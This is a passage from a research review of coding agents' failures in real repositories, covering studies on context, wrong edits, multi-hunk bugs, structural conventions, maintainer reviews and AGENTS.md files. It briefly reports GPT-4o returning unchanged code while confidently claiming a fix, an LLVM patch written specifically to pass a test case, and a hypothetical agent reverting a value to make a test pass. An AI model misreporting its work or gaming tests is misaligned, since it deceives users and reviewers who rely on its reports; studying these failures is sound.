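Length can also be a sign of a harder task. In *WitnessGym* (2026), agents had to write a test that exposes a known kind of bug. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80 percent of cases when the execution context, the record of how the program reaches the bug, was short, and in 52 percent when it was long. All the agents also did worse on the long cases when they did not receive this record, so having more text to read cannot fully explain the drop. The long cases also have more steps to reconstruct.

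Unneeded text costs money even if the model ignores it, because the harness resends it with every call. *CodeNib* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified with a one-dollar limit per task. Removing retrieved code from the prompt after the agent had received it left money for more steps. The agent solved 22 tasks this way that it failed when it fetched code on demand, while the reverse happened on 9 tasks.

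The location of the extra text may matter too. In a small test by Mohammadi and colleagues, adding irrelevant documents to a repository did no harm, since the agents could skip them. When the researchers put irrelevant code inside files that the agents had to edit, Claude Code succeeded in one of six trials and Codex in two of six. In the clean repository, each succeeded in two of three. With so few trials, this is only weak evidence.

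### Whether the account explains failures in real repositories

The strongest results for coherence debt come from programs that the researchers built, where they knew exactly which facts each edit needed. Nobody knows this for a real repository, so Mohammadi and colleagues used an estimate. They took the files connected by imports to the one the agent was editing, and calculated what share of them the agent had read shortly before the edit. They then checked whether agents that had read a larger share were more likely to succeed on SWE-bench Verified.

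Across 122 runs, the score was no better than chance at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. An earlier version seemed to work very well, but only because it included information about the outcome, so the researchers discarded it.

The score is a poor measure of coherence debt, so this result does not refute the idea. Facts the model remembers don't appear in the record of what it read, and models probably remember a lot about the famous projects in SWE-bench. Imports are also a weak guide to what an edit needs. In one of the researchers' own programs, imports revealed only 40 percent of the real connections between files. When the researchers deleted all the needed files, agents got full marks under an uncorrected version of the score for reading files they had just made up.

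Mohammadi and colleagues propose that the agent list, before each edit, the facts it relies on and the file version each one came from, and that the harness record this list. A programmer could then tell whether the agent had never read a fact, had read an old version, or had failed to receive it from another agent. The researchers have so far tried this only on simulated runs and one scripted edit, so it is unclear whether real agents would list their facts accurately.

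Some evidence also suggests that missing facts are not the main problem in ordinary work. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) gave two agents different amounts of written information about a repository, in 288 runs on 17 real tasks. The information made no measurable difference to how often their code was correct, and the paper attributes the failures to a lack of skill in writing the change. The experiment could test only the kind of knowledge that people put in context files, so an agent could still have lacked a fact that nobody had thought to write down, such as the title of a message to the warehouse.

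## Wrong edits in the right place, and changes left incomplete

A model can have the right code in its context window and still write the wrong change. This failure is hard to isolate because a call to a nonexistent function looks the same whether the right name was missing from the context or was there but not used. The most direct test is to add the missing code to the context and check whether the mistake disappears.

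### A wrong name, with and without the right one in view

*CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a programmer writing a Python test for a class named `CaseConverter`. The class was in another file, and its function for converting names was `camel_to_snake`. The test's name mentioned `convert_camel_to_snake`, so CodeGen, a small model of the time, called a function with that name, which did not exist. When the researchers put the class in the prompt, the model wrote `camel_to_snake`, so it had only lacked the function's correct name.

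Supplying code from other files helped less across the whole benchmark, which has about 10,000 unfinished statements. Given only the current file, StarCoder, a larger model, completed 8.8 percent of the Python statements exactly as the programmer had. Adding retrieved code raised that to 15.7 percent, and using the correct answer to choose which code to retrieve raised it to 21.0 percent. Some of the other completions probably worked too, since any difference in wording counted as a failure. Even the better search could also miss relevant code.

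GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made a similar mistake even though the request named the correct variable. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked it to repair a function in Collections-C, a library of data structures. The function returned the item at position `index` when it should have returned the one at position `p`. The developers had fixed the bug by replacing `index` with `p`. GPT-4o instead changed the calculation of `p`, deleted three variables, and used a field called `head` that the data structure did not have, although the structure's definition was in the file it had received.

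### Small changes to real C programs

That task was one of 212 that Chong and colleagues took from the commits (recorded changes) of eight open-source C projects, including the audio and video processor FFmpeg and the network encryption library wolfSSL. Each human solution changed one function in one file, and the median change was 4 lines for a bug fix and 15 for a new feature. The model received the file, the function's name and the developers' description of the change, and had one attempt. Because it didn't have to find where to make the change, the study comes fairly close to testing only its ability to write code.

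Two researchers compared every patch with the developers' version and traced how it would run. They judged 69 of GPT-4o's patches correct, or 33 percent. Two smaller models, Qwen3-Coder and Ministral3, did worse. GPT-4o's 143 failures break down as follows:

| What went wrong | Patches |
|---|---|
| The attempted fix or feature was wrong | 76 |
| The code used names that do not exist | 29 |
| The code came back unchanged | 15 |
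| The patch fixed only some of the faulty places in the function | 14 |
| The patch deleted code unrelated to the task | 9 |

GPT-4o corrected only one of two places where a function failed to release memory. When asked to add support for one special character, it deleted the code for three others. In another case, it returned a function unchanged with a confident statement that the bug was fixed.

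Some of these failures have other causes. The models were given only one file, and in one task all three made up names for parts of a table whose real names may have been in a different file. Another request said only "Fix a use after free" (a bug where code uses memory it has already released), without saying where the bug was. The models are also old or small, and they could not build their code to check it.

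GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 60 percent in two small libraries to 13 percent in FFmpeg. The functions it changed correctly averaged 50 lines, while the others averaged 106. Long functions may be harder to change, or they may just be more common in the harder projects.

### Agents that edited the right functions

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, looked for the same problem in coding agents. They analysed 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. They compared each run with the reference patch, the solution that the project's developers wrote, in three stages:

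1. Search: what share of the files in the reference patch did the agent open?
2. Read: what share of the functions in the reference patch did it see?
3. Edit: what share of those functions did it change?

They assigned each failed run to the first stage where the share fell below half. If it never did, the agent had reached and edited the right functions but produced a wrong patch. These are the results for two of the models in SWE-agent, as percentages of failed runs:

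| Model and benchmark | Failed at search | Failed at reading | Edited the wrong functions | Edited the right functions wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 6.7 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench Verified | 9.1 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 18.8 | 41.3 | 8.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench Verified | 28.0 | 39.8 | 11.1 | 21.1 |

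On SWE-bench Verified, the five more capable models edited the right functions in 60 to 69 percent of their failures with SWE-agent and OpenHands. In the third harness, which offers only shell commands, the figure was 58 to 68 percent for three of the five and 33 to 40 percent for the other two. On PolyBench, the agents more often failed to open the right file or see the right function. The finding therefore describes a set of well-known Python projects better than maintenance in general.

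Even on SWE-bench Verified, these figures do not show that weak code-writing caused two thirds of the failures. An agent counts as having edited the right functions if it edited at least half of those changed in the reference patch. The reference patch changes 2.1 functions on average, so an agent that edited only one of two would count. If the threshold is raised to 70 percent, the share of failures in which the agent edited the right functions falls to between 53 and 59 percent.

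The comparison also covers only the functions that the developers changed, and leaves out code they just had to read. When Kim and colleagues added the functions that directly call the changed ones or are called by them, the average share of relevant files that agents had opened fell from 76 to 29 percent. An agent may not have needed all of those files, but it could easily have edited the right function without knowing how a neighbouring one works. Some of these failures may therefore have happened because the agent lacked information.

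Unfair tests may also cause some of these failures. If a hidden test rejects a valid patch, the run looks like a wrong edit in the right place. GPT-5 edited the right functions in about 111 of its failed runs, and OpenAI's audit suggests that about 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed.

### Correct code that agents overwrote

Kim and colleagues sorted all 914 such failures from SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified by comparing the agents' edits with the reference patch:

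| Pattern | Share of the 914 failures |
|---|---|
| Several edits to the right file, none of which lasted | 29.1% |
| A nearly correct edit that the agent later overwrote or spoiled | 10.6% |
| The right place but the wrong logic | 33.0% |
| The right file but the wrong function | 17.6% |
| An incomplete fix or a missed unusual case | 7.9% |
| No edit to the right file | 1.8% |

They call the first two patterns, which together make up 39.7 percent, coherence collapse. The labels are rough. The last row hardly fits in a group meant for edits to the right functions, and small changes to the sorting rule moved the share of coherence collapse to between 36 and 56 percent. A second researcher independently labelled 100 of the failures and agreed with the rule on the broad category in 90.

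In one example, GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. It found the right lines and rewrote them twice, each time with the wrong approach. Its next two edits failed because they targeted text that its earlier edits had already changed. It then stopped editing that file and submitted a change to an unrelated one.

Another Django task was to stop a text field from adding a length check when it had no maximum length. At step 34, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same condition as the developers. Fourteen steps later it repeated the fix, but replaced a larger block of text and deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the original error.

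Long runs do not explain this second kind of failure. Agents spoiled a nearly correct edit in about 10 percent of failures, whether the run was short or long. Repeated edits that did not last appeared in 10.5 percent of failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9 percent in the longest quarter, but the longest runs may have been long because the agent kept redoing its work.

In five runs, including the one by Qwen3-32B, the agent at some point produced a patch identical to the official solution except for spacing. A checkpoint, a saved copy that the agent can return to, would have preserved it. Kim and colleagues recovered the five patches from the records and submitted them to the benchmark, where all five passed every test. This shows that the agents had solved the tasks, though patches that match the official solution would be expected to pass.

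A working checkpoint system would be harder to build. The researchers knew which edits to save because they had the reference patch. Without it, an agent would have to decide by running tests, and the simplest version they describe relies on the fail-to-pass tests, which SWE-bench hides from the agent. It could also require 10 to 40 times as many test runs. The benefit would be limited too, since the five runs are about half a percent of the 914 failures, and adding the 25 where the agent came very close to the reference patch brings the total to 3 percent.

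Kim and colleagues tested only one remedy in new runs, which was to help the agent recognise the right file. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference patch changes, a message confirmed that the file was relevant. This raised its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 66.0 to 70.6 percent. They then replaced the reference patch with a vote, confirming any file that at least three of the six other models had opened. The resolve rate was 69.0 percent, with 39 tasks gained and 24 lost relative to the runs without messages, a difference that could be due to chance. About half of the files chosen by vote were not in the reference patch. The experiment also provides little evidence about overwriting, because confirming that a file is relevant does not protect a correct edit in it.

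Sometimes an agent's own reasoning shows that it had the information it needed, so supplying it again is unlikely to help. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) studies runs in which an agent acknowledges a problem and carries on anyway. The paper treats this as a warning sign and uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for it in run records.

### How one change requires others

An edit can be correct by itself and still be incomplete. Gu and colleagues point out that a seemingly small refactoring can require changes throughout a program. They report that current tools may do well at large migrations made up of simple edits but struggle when a change crosses the boundaries between components.

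Suppose the owner of the invented shop wants all amounts in whole cents, to avoid rounding errors. An agent changes `order_total` so that an order of $49.90 gives 4990 instead of 49.9:

```
def order_total(order):
    return round(100 * sum(item.price for item in order.items))
```

The new function is correct, but other parts of the shop still expect dollars:

| What depends on the old value | What has to change | What happens otherwise |
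|---|---|---|
| The checkout page | It must convert cents to dollars for display | The customer sees a price of $4,990 |
| The invoice page | It must do the same | Old invoices reprint at 100 times the amount |
| A test that expects 49.9 | It must expect 4990 | The test fails, and an agent may restore the old value to make it pass |
| Totals already saved in the database | Someone must multiply each by 100, once | The yearly report adds dollars to cents |

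The agent can find the two pages by searching for `order_total`. The saved totals are harder to find, because the yearly report reads them from the database without calling the function. Converting them is also risky, because running the conversion twice would make every old total 100 times too large.

### Success as the edits spread out

Studies of multi-hunk bugs measure how well models handle changes in several places. A hunk is a block of neighbouring changed lines, and fixing a multi-hunk bug requires at least two separate hunks. In *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches*, Nashid, Hassan and colleagues (2025) collected 372 such bugs from open-source Java projects. They told six models exactly where each bug was and showed them the faulty code and the failing tests. The best model, o4-mini, repaired 27 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each. No model repaired any of the 11 bugs whose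 fixes were scattered over unrelated parts of the program.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four coding agents on the same bugs and 32 more from Python projects. For the Java bugs, the agents could run the failing tests any number of times. A repair counted as successful if no test failed afterwards.

| Where the edits belonged | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
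|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 65 | 100% | 92% | 49% | 25% |
| Several functions in one file | 201 | 93% | 85% | 50% | 32% |
| Several files in one package (a folder of related code) | 72 | 88% | 90% | 26% | 19% |
| Related packages | 51 | 92% | 92% | 35% | 24% |
| Unrelated packages | 15 | 87% | 73% | 33% | 13% |

Claude Code ran Sonnet 4.5 and Codex ran GPT-5, models that are now more than a year old. Both agents' success rates fell only modestly as the edits spread out, and not with every increase in spread. Together with the earlier result, this suggests that better models and repeated testing had removed most of the difficulty for bugs of this size. However, the bugs come from public projects, so some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data.

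The number of places matters less when every edit is the same. Nashid and colleagues express this as hunk divergence:

divergence = ln(n) × average difference between two hunks

Here n is the number of hunks, and the difference between two hunks ranges from 0 to 1 depending on their wording, their position in the code and the distance between their files. Five identical hunks have a divergence of 0, while five completely different ones have a divergence of ln(5) × 1, or about 1.61. The bugs that Claude Code repaired had an average divergence of 0.44, and those it failed to repair averaged 0.62.

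All the agents failed to repair the same 12 bugs. The fix for one of these changed how a library handles errors and needed 26 hunks in 16 files. But seven of the 12 needed edits in only one file, and in seven cases at least one agent had changed all the right files. Eight of the 12 came from one project, Jackson Databind, where much of the behaviour depends on class inheritance and on annotations, which are labels attached to the code.

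The study also counted failing tests before and after each patch. The number rose in 1.7 percent of Claude Code's attempts and 2.5 percent of Codex's, compared with 10 to 11 percent for the other two agents. The worst patch added 543 failures. These figures leave out some regressions, because a patch that repairs three tests and breaks two counts as an improvement.

They are even less informative about regressions in successful patches, which by definition leave no test failing. Claude Code repaired 375 bugs but changed every file that the developers had changed in only 267 cases, so at least 108 of its successful patches did not change all of those files. Many of these patches may be equally good solutions, but some could be incomplete in ways that no test covers.

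### Compiler errors, type checks and static analysis

A compiler rejects code that uses undeclared names, and in many languages it also rejects values of the wrong type. Python programmers can get similar warnings from a separate type checker. Static analysis checks for likely faults, such as the use of memory the code has already released, without running the program. An agent can use all of these before it runs any tests.

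Agents that can build the program almost always submit code that compiles. In *Beyond Accuracy*, 94 to 100 percent of the patches compiled, but the share of bugs repaired ranged from 27 to 93 percent.

The earlier experiment with o4-mini shows how fixing one kind of error can expose another:

| What o4-mini received | Did not compile | Compiled but failed tests | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty functions | 215 | 57 | 100 |
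| The whole files | 81 | 186 | 105 |
| The faulty functions and similar past repairs | 197 | 59 | 116 |
| The same, with compiler errors and test failures sent back | 205 | 34 | 133 |

When given whole files, the model produced far more patches that compiled but repaired only five more bugs. The files presumably supplied names it had been missing, but it then got the logic wrong. Sending errors back to the model raised the share of bugs repaired from 31 to 36 percent. Slightly more patches failed to compile, so the gain seems to have come from feedback on test failures rather than on compiler errors.

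Compiler errors remain a serious obstacle in some large systems. *LLVM-Bench* (2026) tests models and agents on LLVM, a large C++ project for building compilers. Of the incorrect patches, 64 percent could not be applied to the files and another 18 percent did not build. Only 0.5 percent changed the right lines and built, but failed a test.

*LLVM-Bench* and Kim and colleagues sort failures differently, so their findings may not conflict even though they look opposite. *LLVM-Bench* first checks whether a patch builds, while Kim and colleagues first check whether it is in the right place. If a patch changes the right function but uses an undeclared name, *LLVM-Bench* counts it as a build failure, and Kim and colleagues count it as a wrong edit in the right place.

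Chong and colleagues ran Clang's static analyser on the patches for their 212 tasks. It reported 159 problems in GPT-4o's code and 61 in the developers' code. Of GPT-4o's problems, 71 were undeclared names or other errors that normally stop a program from compiling, which leaves 88. The developers' code had slightly more warnings about null pointers, which can crash a program, so a warning does not prove that a patch is wrong. The researchers used the warnings only for grading, so the study does not measure how much a model would improve if given them.

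None of these tools check whether code does what somebody wanted. If a model returns a function unchanged, it still compiles. Tests can miss wrong patches too. Only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches were correct. The researchers could run the project's tests on 56 of the 75, and all 56 passed, so at least 46 wrong patches passed. Many of the original fixes had come without a test for the bug. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) gives examples of LLVM patches that passed the automatic checks but were judged invalid by an expert. One contained a comment describing a "specific fix for the test case".

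The change to `order_total` would also get past a type checker, because 49.9 and 4990 are both numbers. A programmer can make the mistake easier to catch by naming the new function `order_total_cents` and deleting the old one. Any page that still calls `order_total` then causes an error, which a type checker can report before a customer sees the wrong price. The totals in the database would still need to be converted.

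## Following the project's structure and conventions

A patch can fulfill the request, pass every test and still be a poor addition to the program. Programmers rely on the way a project's work is divided among files and functions to find code and change it safely. Tests check the code's results, so they rarely show whether new code respects that division.

### Two patches that do the same thing

In the invented shop, the `publish` function that sends all messages also holds the address of each program, tries again when a delivery fails, and keeps a record of what it sent. An agent that adds cancellations might write this:

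```
def cancel_order(order):
    order.status = "cancelled"
    order.save()
    requests.post("http://warehouse.local/messages",
                  json={"title": "order_void", "order": order.id})
```

A version that reuses the shop's code is shorter:

```
def cancel_order(order):
    order.status = "cancelled"
    order.save()
    publish("order_void", order.id)
```

Both versions keep the order in the database and send the warehouse the right title. A test that cancels an order and checks that the message arrived will pass with either. But if the warehouse program is restarting at that moment, the first version loses the message because it never retries. When the warehouse program moves to a new address, somebody will update `publish` without knowing that `cancel_order` contains a copy of the old address.

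The first version bypasses an abstraction, which is code that handles the details of a job so the rest of the program doesn't have to. Agents can also duplicate a helper by writing, say, a second function to calculate refunds when the shop already has one. Or they can spread a small feature over unrelated files. For example, an agent might add a separate check for cancelled orders to the account page, the invoice page and the yearly report, even though all three get their orders from one function that could do the checking.

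Programmers complained about patches that ignored existing code when tools first began editing whole programs. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation*, Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2025) watched eight students and eight professional developers do 48 small tasks with GitHub Copilot or GPT-Engineer. The tool ignored existing code in 12 of the 24 tasks that involved editing an existing program. One participant found it weird that the tool had "decided to give me a new function in favor of my old functions".

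Incomplete requests explain some of the participants' trouble. In 20 of the 48 tasks, they said something aloud and then left it out of their written request. But one participant named the exact piece of text to extend, and GPT-Engineer neither changed nor used it. The tool ran on GPT-3.5, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

### A benchmark that checks structure

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 21 small C++ programs. Each comes with a request that a model can fulfil either by following the program's structure or by taking a tempting shortcut. A solution must pass both hidden tests of its behaviour and a hidden script that checks its structure, although the request doesn't mention structure.

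One of the programs already had code for reading and validating search filters. The task was to accept a filter typed on a single line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. The intended solution converts the line into the program's own filter format and passes it to the existing code. The script rejects solutions that interpret numbers or duplicate the error messages instead of leaving this to the existing code. None of the 23 configurations (a model used either directly or as an agent) passed. In another program, where the code to reuse was easier to recognise, all but one passed.

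The 483 attempts ended as follows:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests and the structure check | 36.2% |
| Passed the tests but failed the structure check | 13.3% |
| Failed only the tests | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 10.4% |
| Did not build | 8.7% |

About a quarter of the solutions that passed the tests failed on structure, and an ordinary benchmark would have counted them as successes. But half of all attempts failed the tests or did not build, so the average score of 36.2 percent mostly reflects those failures rather than structure. The setup probably made such failures more common, because models had to return complete files and even the agents could only read the program, not run their code before grading.

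GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, each solving 12 of the 21 tasks when run as agents. Agents averaged 45 percent, compared with 28 percent for models used directly. Scores were lowest on tasks about keeping parts of a program from depending on one another unnecessarily, where only 2 of 46 attempts succeeded. There were only two such tasks, so the success rate could be quite different on other tasks of this kind.

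The structure checks also depend on the researchers' idea of good design. In one task, models had to extend a function named `add` to four types of number. Most wrote a separate version for each type, but the script required a single general version. Duplication would matter for a long function, but this one has a single line, and plenty of programmers would accept four copies. Another check looks for names such as `SortView`. Zhu and colleagues defend it as a test of whether new code follows the program's existing pattern, and they tried their checks on several good and bad solutions to each task. Even so, a sound solution with an unexpected name could fail, as happens with some hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified.

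### Adding structural rules to the same task

In that benchmark, models had to infer the structure from the code. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) instead gave models explicit structural rules and measured how much harder those rules made the work. Most of the experiment concerns new programs, so it is only indirect evidence about maintenance. Its advantage is that it varied the rules while keeping the required behaviour the same.

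Agents had to build a backend, the part of a website that runs on a server and stores its data. The site lets people publish articles and comment on them. Every agent received the same exact description of 19 operations, such as posting a comment, and faced the same 291 checks of the results. The rules came in four levels:

- Level 0 names only a web framework, which is ready-made code for building websites.
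- Level 1 adds one rule. The agent must either divide the code into four layers, each in its own folder, or use a particular database.
- Level 2 combines two rules.
- Level 3 requires the layers, the database and an object-relational mapper, a library that lets a program handle database records like its other data.

With eight frameworks, this made 80 tasks. A run that broke a structural rule scored zero. These are the average shares of checks passed by four of the combinations of model and harness:

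| Model and harness | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 in mini-SWE-agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |

The eight combinations that passed more than half of the checks at level 0 fell from an average of about 78 percent there to about 49 percent at level 3. GPT-5.2 partly recovered at level 3, perhaps because the mapper made it clearer how the code should reach the data. The first three models in the table attempted only 16 of the 80 tasks, so their scores at each level come from a dozen runs.

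Much of the loss came from the database. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points on average and requiring SQLite by 14, compared with 9 for the four layers and less than 2 for the mapper. Besides following rules about how to arrange code, an agent that must use a database also has to set up another system and use it correctly, while an agent at level 0 can store the data in whatever way is easiest. The 9 points for the layers are therefore a better estimate of how much structure alone lowers scores.

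Dente and colleagues also classified the failed runs of two models. About 71 percent were logic errors, in which the server started but gave wrong results. Nearly half of those errors concerned the database, such as queries that returned the wrong records or incorrect use of the mapper. Failures to handle logins were common with one model. With the other, half of the logic errors occurred because the Fastify framework rejects certain requests if they have no content.

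Broken structural rules accounted for at most 1 percent of the failed runs, and scoring those runs as if the rules did not exist barely changes the average loss. The agents evidently could follow a structure when the request stated it, but their code then worked less well. The shortcuts in *Needle in the Repo* therefore seem to come more from failing to notice or value an unstated structure than from being unable to write code that follows one.

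Unstated conventions may also explain some of the differences among frameworks. On average across three models, agents passed 49 percent of the checks with Flask, which leaves most decisions to the programmer, but only about 25 percent with Django and FastAPI, which do more automatically according to their own conventions. Hono is an exception, because it is as simple as the easier frameworks but had the lowest score, 18.5 percent.

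A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to maintenance. Dente and colleagues took five working versions of the backend, all with layers, PostgreSQL and a mapper, and removed one or more features, such as comments. Agents had to restore them from the description and the remaining code. The 20 tasks involved between 161 and 2,604 lines. GPT-5.2 in OpenHands restored everything correctly in 55 percent of cases, the best result, while the weakest combination of model and agent framework did so in 13 percent.

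Every combination of model and agent that also attempted level 3 from scratch had a higher rate of complete success on these tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, for instance, fully completed 38 percent of them, compared with 8 percent from scratch. The existing code may have served as a useful example, but adding a missing feature is also much less work than building a whole backend. The experiment did not include versions of these projects without the structure, so it cannot show how much the structure itself lowered the success rate.

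### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers ultimately judge whether a patch fits, since they decide which changes to merge into the official version. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI models as they would review real ones. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

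The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. All 47 had been merged into these projects years before, yet the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, used that figure as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34 percent of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50 percent.

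After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection, all of them common enough to matter: the patch did not really solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it ignored the project's standards. The news site The Decoder emphasises that many of the rejected patches had functional errors and not just poor style. Weak tests therefore explain a good part of the gap, and problems with structure and conventions explain only the rest.

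The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was clearly weaker than that of Anthropic's models. This suggests that model developers can improve how well a model follows a project's style separately from correctness.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas people usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the review more lenient, and they could not run the project's automatic checks, which is unusual.

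The 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests covered 27 tasks, and METR's maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those tasks. OpenAI found serious flaws in most of the 138 Verified tasks it audited, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI had picked tasks that its model kept failing, while METR's 27 came from three projects and were not a random sample.

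### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Agents now send many pull requests to public projects, so researchers can study real decisions to merge or reject them, but these are hard to interpret because maintainers often don't explain them. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests by agents. In 36 percent, they found clear evidence that the agent's change was at fault, such as failing tests. Another 31 percent were rejected because of the workflow, for example because somebody else had already made the change. The remaining 33 percent had no visible reason for rejection.

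Two other studies also found that rejected pull requests often don't show what was wrong with the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests and found that reviewers had never properly engaged with 38 percent of them. Another 31 percent failed for reasons such as duplicating an existing pull request, and only 22 percent failed because of the code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback on 68 percent of the pull requests in its sample. It also found seven reasons for rejection that appeared only for agents' work, including a lack of confidence in AI and changes that were too big.

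Some maintainers object more to the source of the code than to its contents. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", a term for careless AI-generated work. Their stated reasons included failed builds and ignored contribution guidelines, but also opposition to AI on principle. Some said only that the code looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of these pull requests without comment. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a change did not fit the program.

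*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8 percent of agents' pull requests, compared with 91.0 percent of people's. The most common reasons for rejecting the agents' work were that the project had moved on or that the change was too complex.

The gap is wider in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow code. It compares 1,059 pull requests by agents with 953 by people under the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35 percent of the agents' pull requests and 53 percent of the people's. About 95 percent of the approved pull requests in each group were merged. The difference therefore arises at review, though the study did not establish what the reviewers objected to.

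Accepted pull requests can also reveal problems of fit. Peralta and colleagues read 364 of them and found that in 15 percent, a reviewer had asked for revisions or made some before merging. These revisions commonly concerned missing tests, settings for automatic checks or the project's own conventions, and less often the main purpose of the change. Most of the others were merged with no visible revision.

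In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) looked for a more specific sign that a contributor had overlooked existing code. He used a script to search 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for the names of functions and files that already existed elsewhere in the repository. Such names appeared in 6.5 percent of the comments, and more often in larger repositories. In one case, an agent had documented one function, and the reviewer pointed to another that people more often use for the job.

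Reviewers pointed people to existing code about as often as they pointed agents to it, so people evidently often overlook parts of a large program too. The comparison is imperfect because the script missed many references, and because many of the agents' pull requests came through the account of a project developer who may have corrected the code first. Farrag cites a separate study of one Python project, crewAI, in which agents often missed chances to reuse code.

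### Convention files as a remedy

Two experiments tested whether convention files such as AGENTS.md help agents solve more tasks, and neither found a clear benefit. Writing a project's rules down in such a file should help if agents follow stated rules but miss unstated ones. More than 60,000 public repositories contain a convention file, and the companies that make agents recommend them.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested Claude Code, Qwen Code, and Codex with two models. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, whose projects had no convention files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less famous projects whose developers had written convention files. They also had the agents generate convention files using the commands the agents' makers provide for this.

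| Convention file | Change in tasks solved, SWE-bench | Change in tasks solved, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by an agent | −0.5 points | −2 points |
| Written by developers | not available | +2.4 points |

Any of these changes could be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Both kinds of file raised the average cost of a task by about a fifth. The agents read more files, ran more tests and used more tokens on reasoning.

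The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used the tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But an overview of the repository, which most of the files included, did not help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to leave out generated files for now and to write only what an agent could not learn from the existing documentation, such as unusual conventions.

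The second experiment is the one behind *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, which compared three ways of supplying written guidance on the same tasks:

| Agent | No guidance | Convention file in the prompt | Set of documents to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The experiment had so few tasks that it would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57 percent of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks. The result mainly rules out a very large benefit from files like these.

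One failure that the paper attributes to a lack of skill may have come from a lack of guidance. An agent had to make a program renew its login before the login expired, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. The paper treats this as a poor design choice, but a sentence in the convention file about when to renew logins might well have prevented it. The file contained no such sentence, and the paper leaves open whether task-specific guidance would help.

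The two experiments had similar results for correctness but seem to differ on how the convention file affects the amount of work the agent does. In one of the three projects in the second experiment, the file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and it finished about a quarter sooner with the file. This saving was measured on only five tasks, and Codex showed none. Still, the result suggests that the effect depends on the file's instructions, since an instruction to test thoroughly adds work while a warning about slow tests can reduce it.

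The paper attributes conflicting results in this field to how difficult the tasks are for each agent. A file can change the outcome only if a task is neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, and the tasks that meet this condition vary by agent. Six of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for only one of the two agents. This variation may well add noise to small studies. But the paper applies the idea to Gloaguen and colleagues as though they had tested only Claude, when three of their four models were from other companies.

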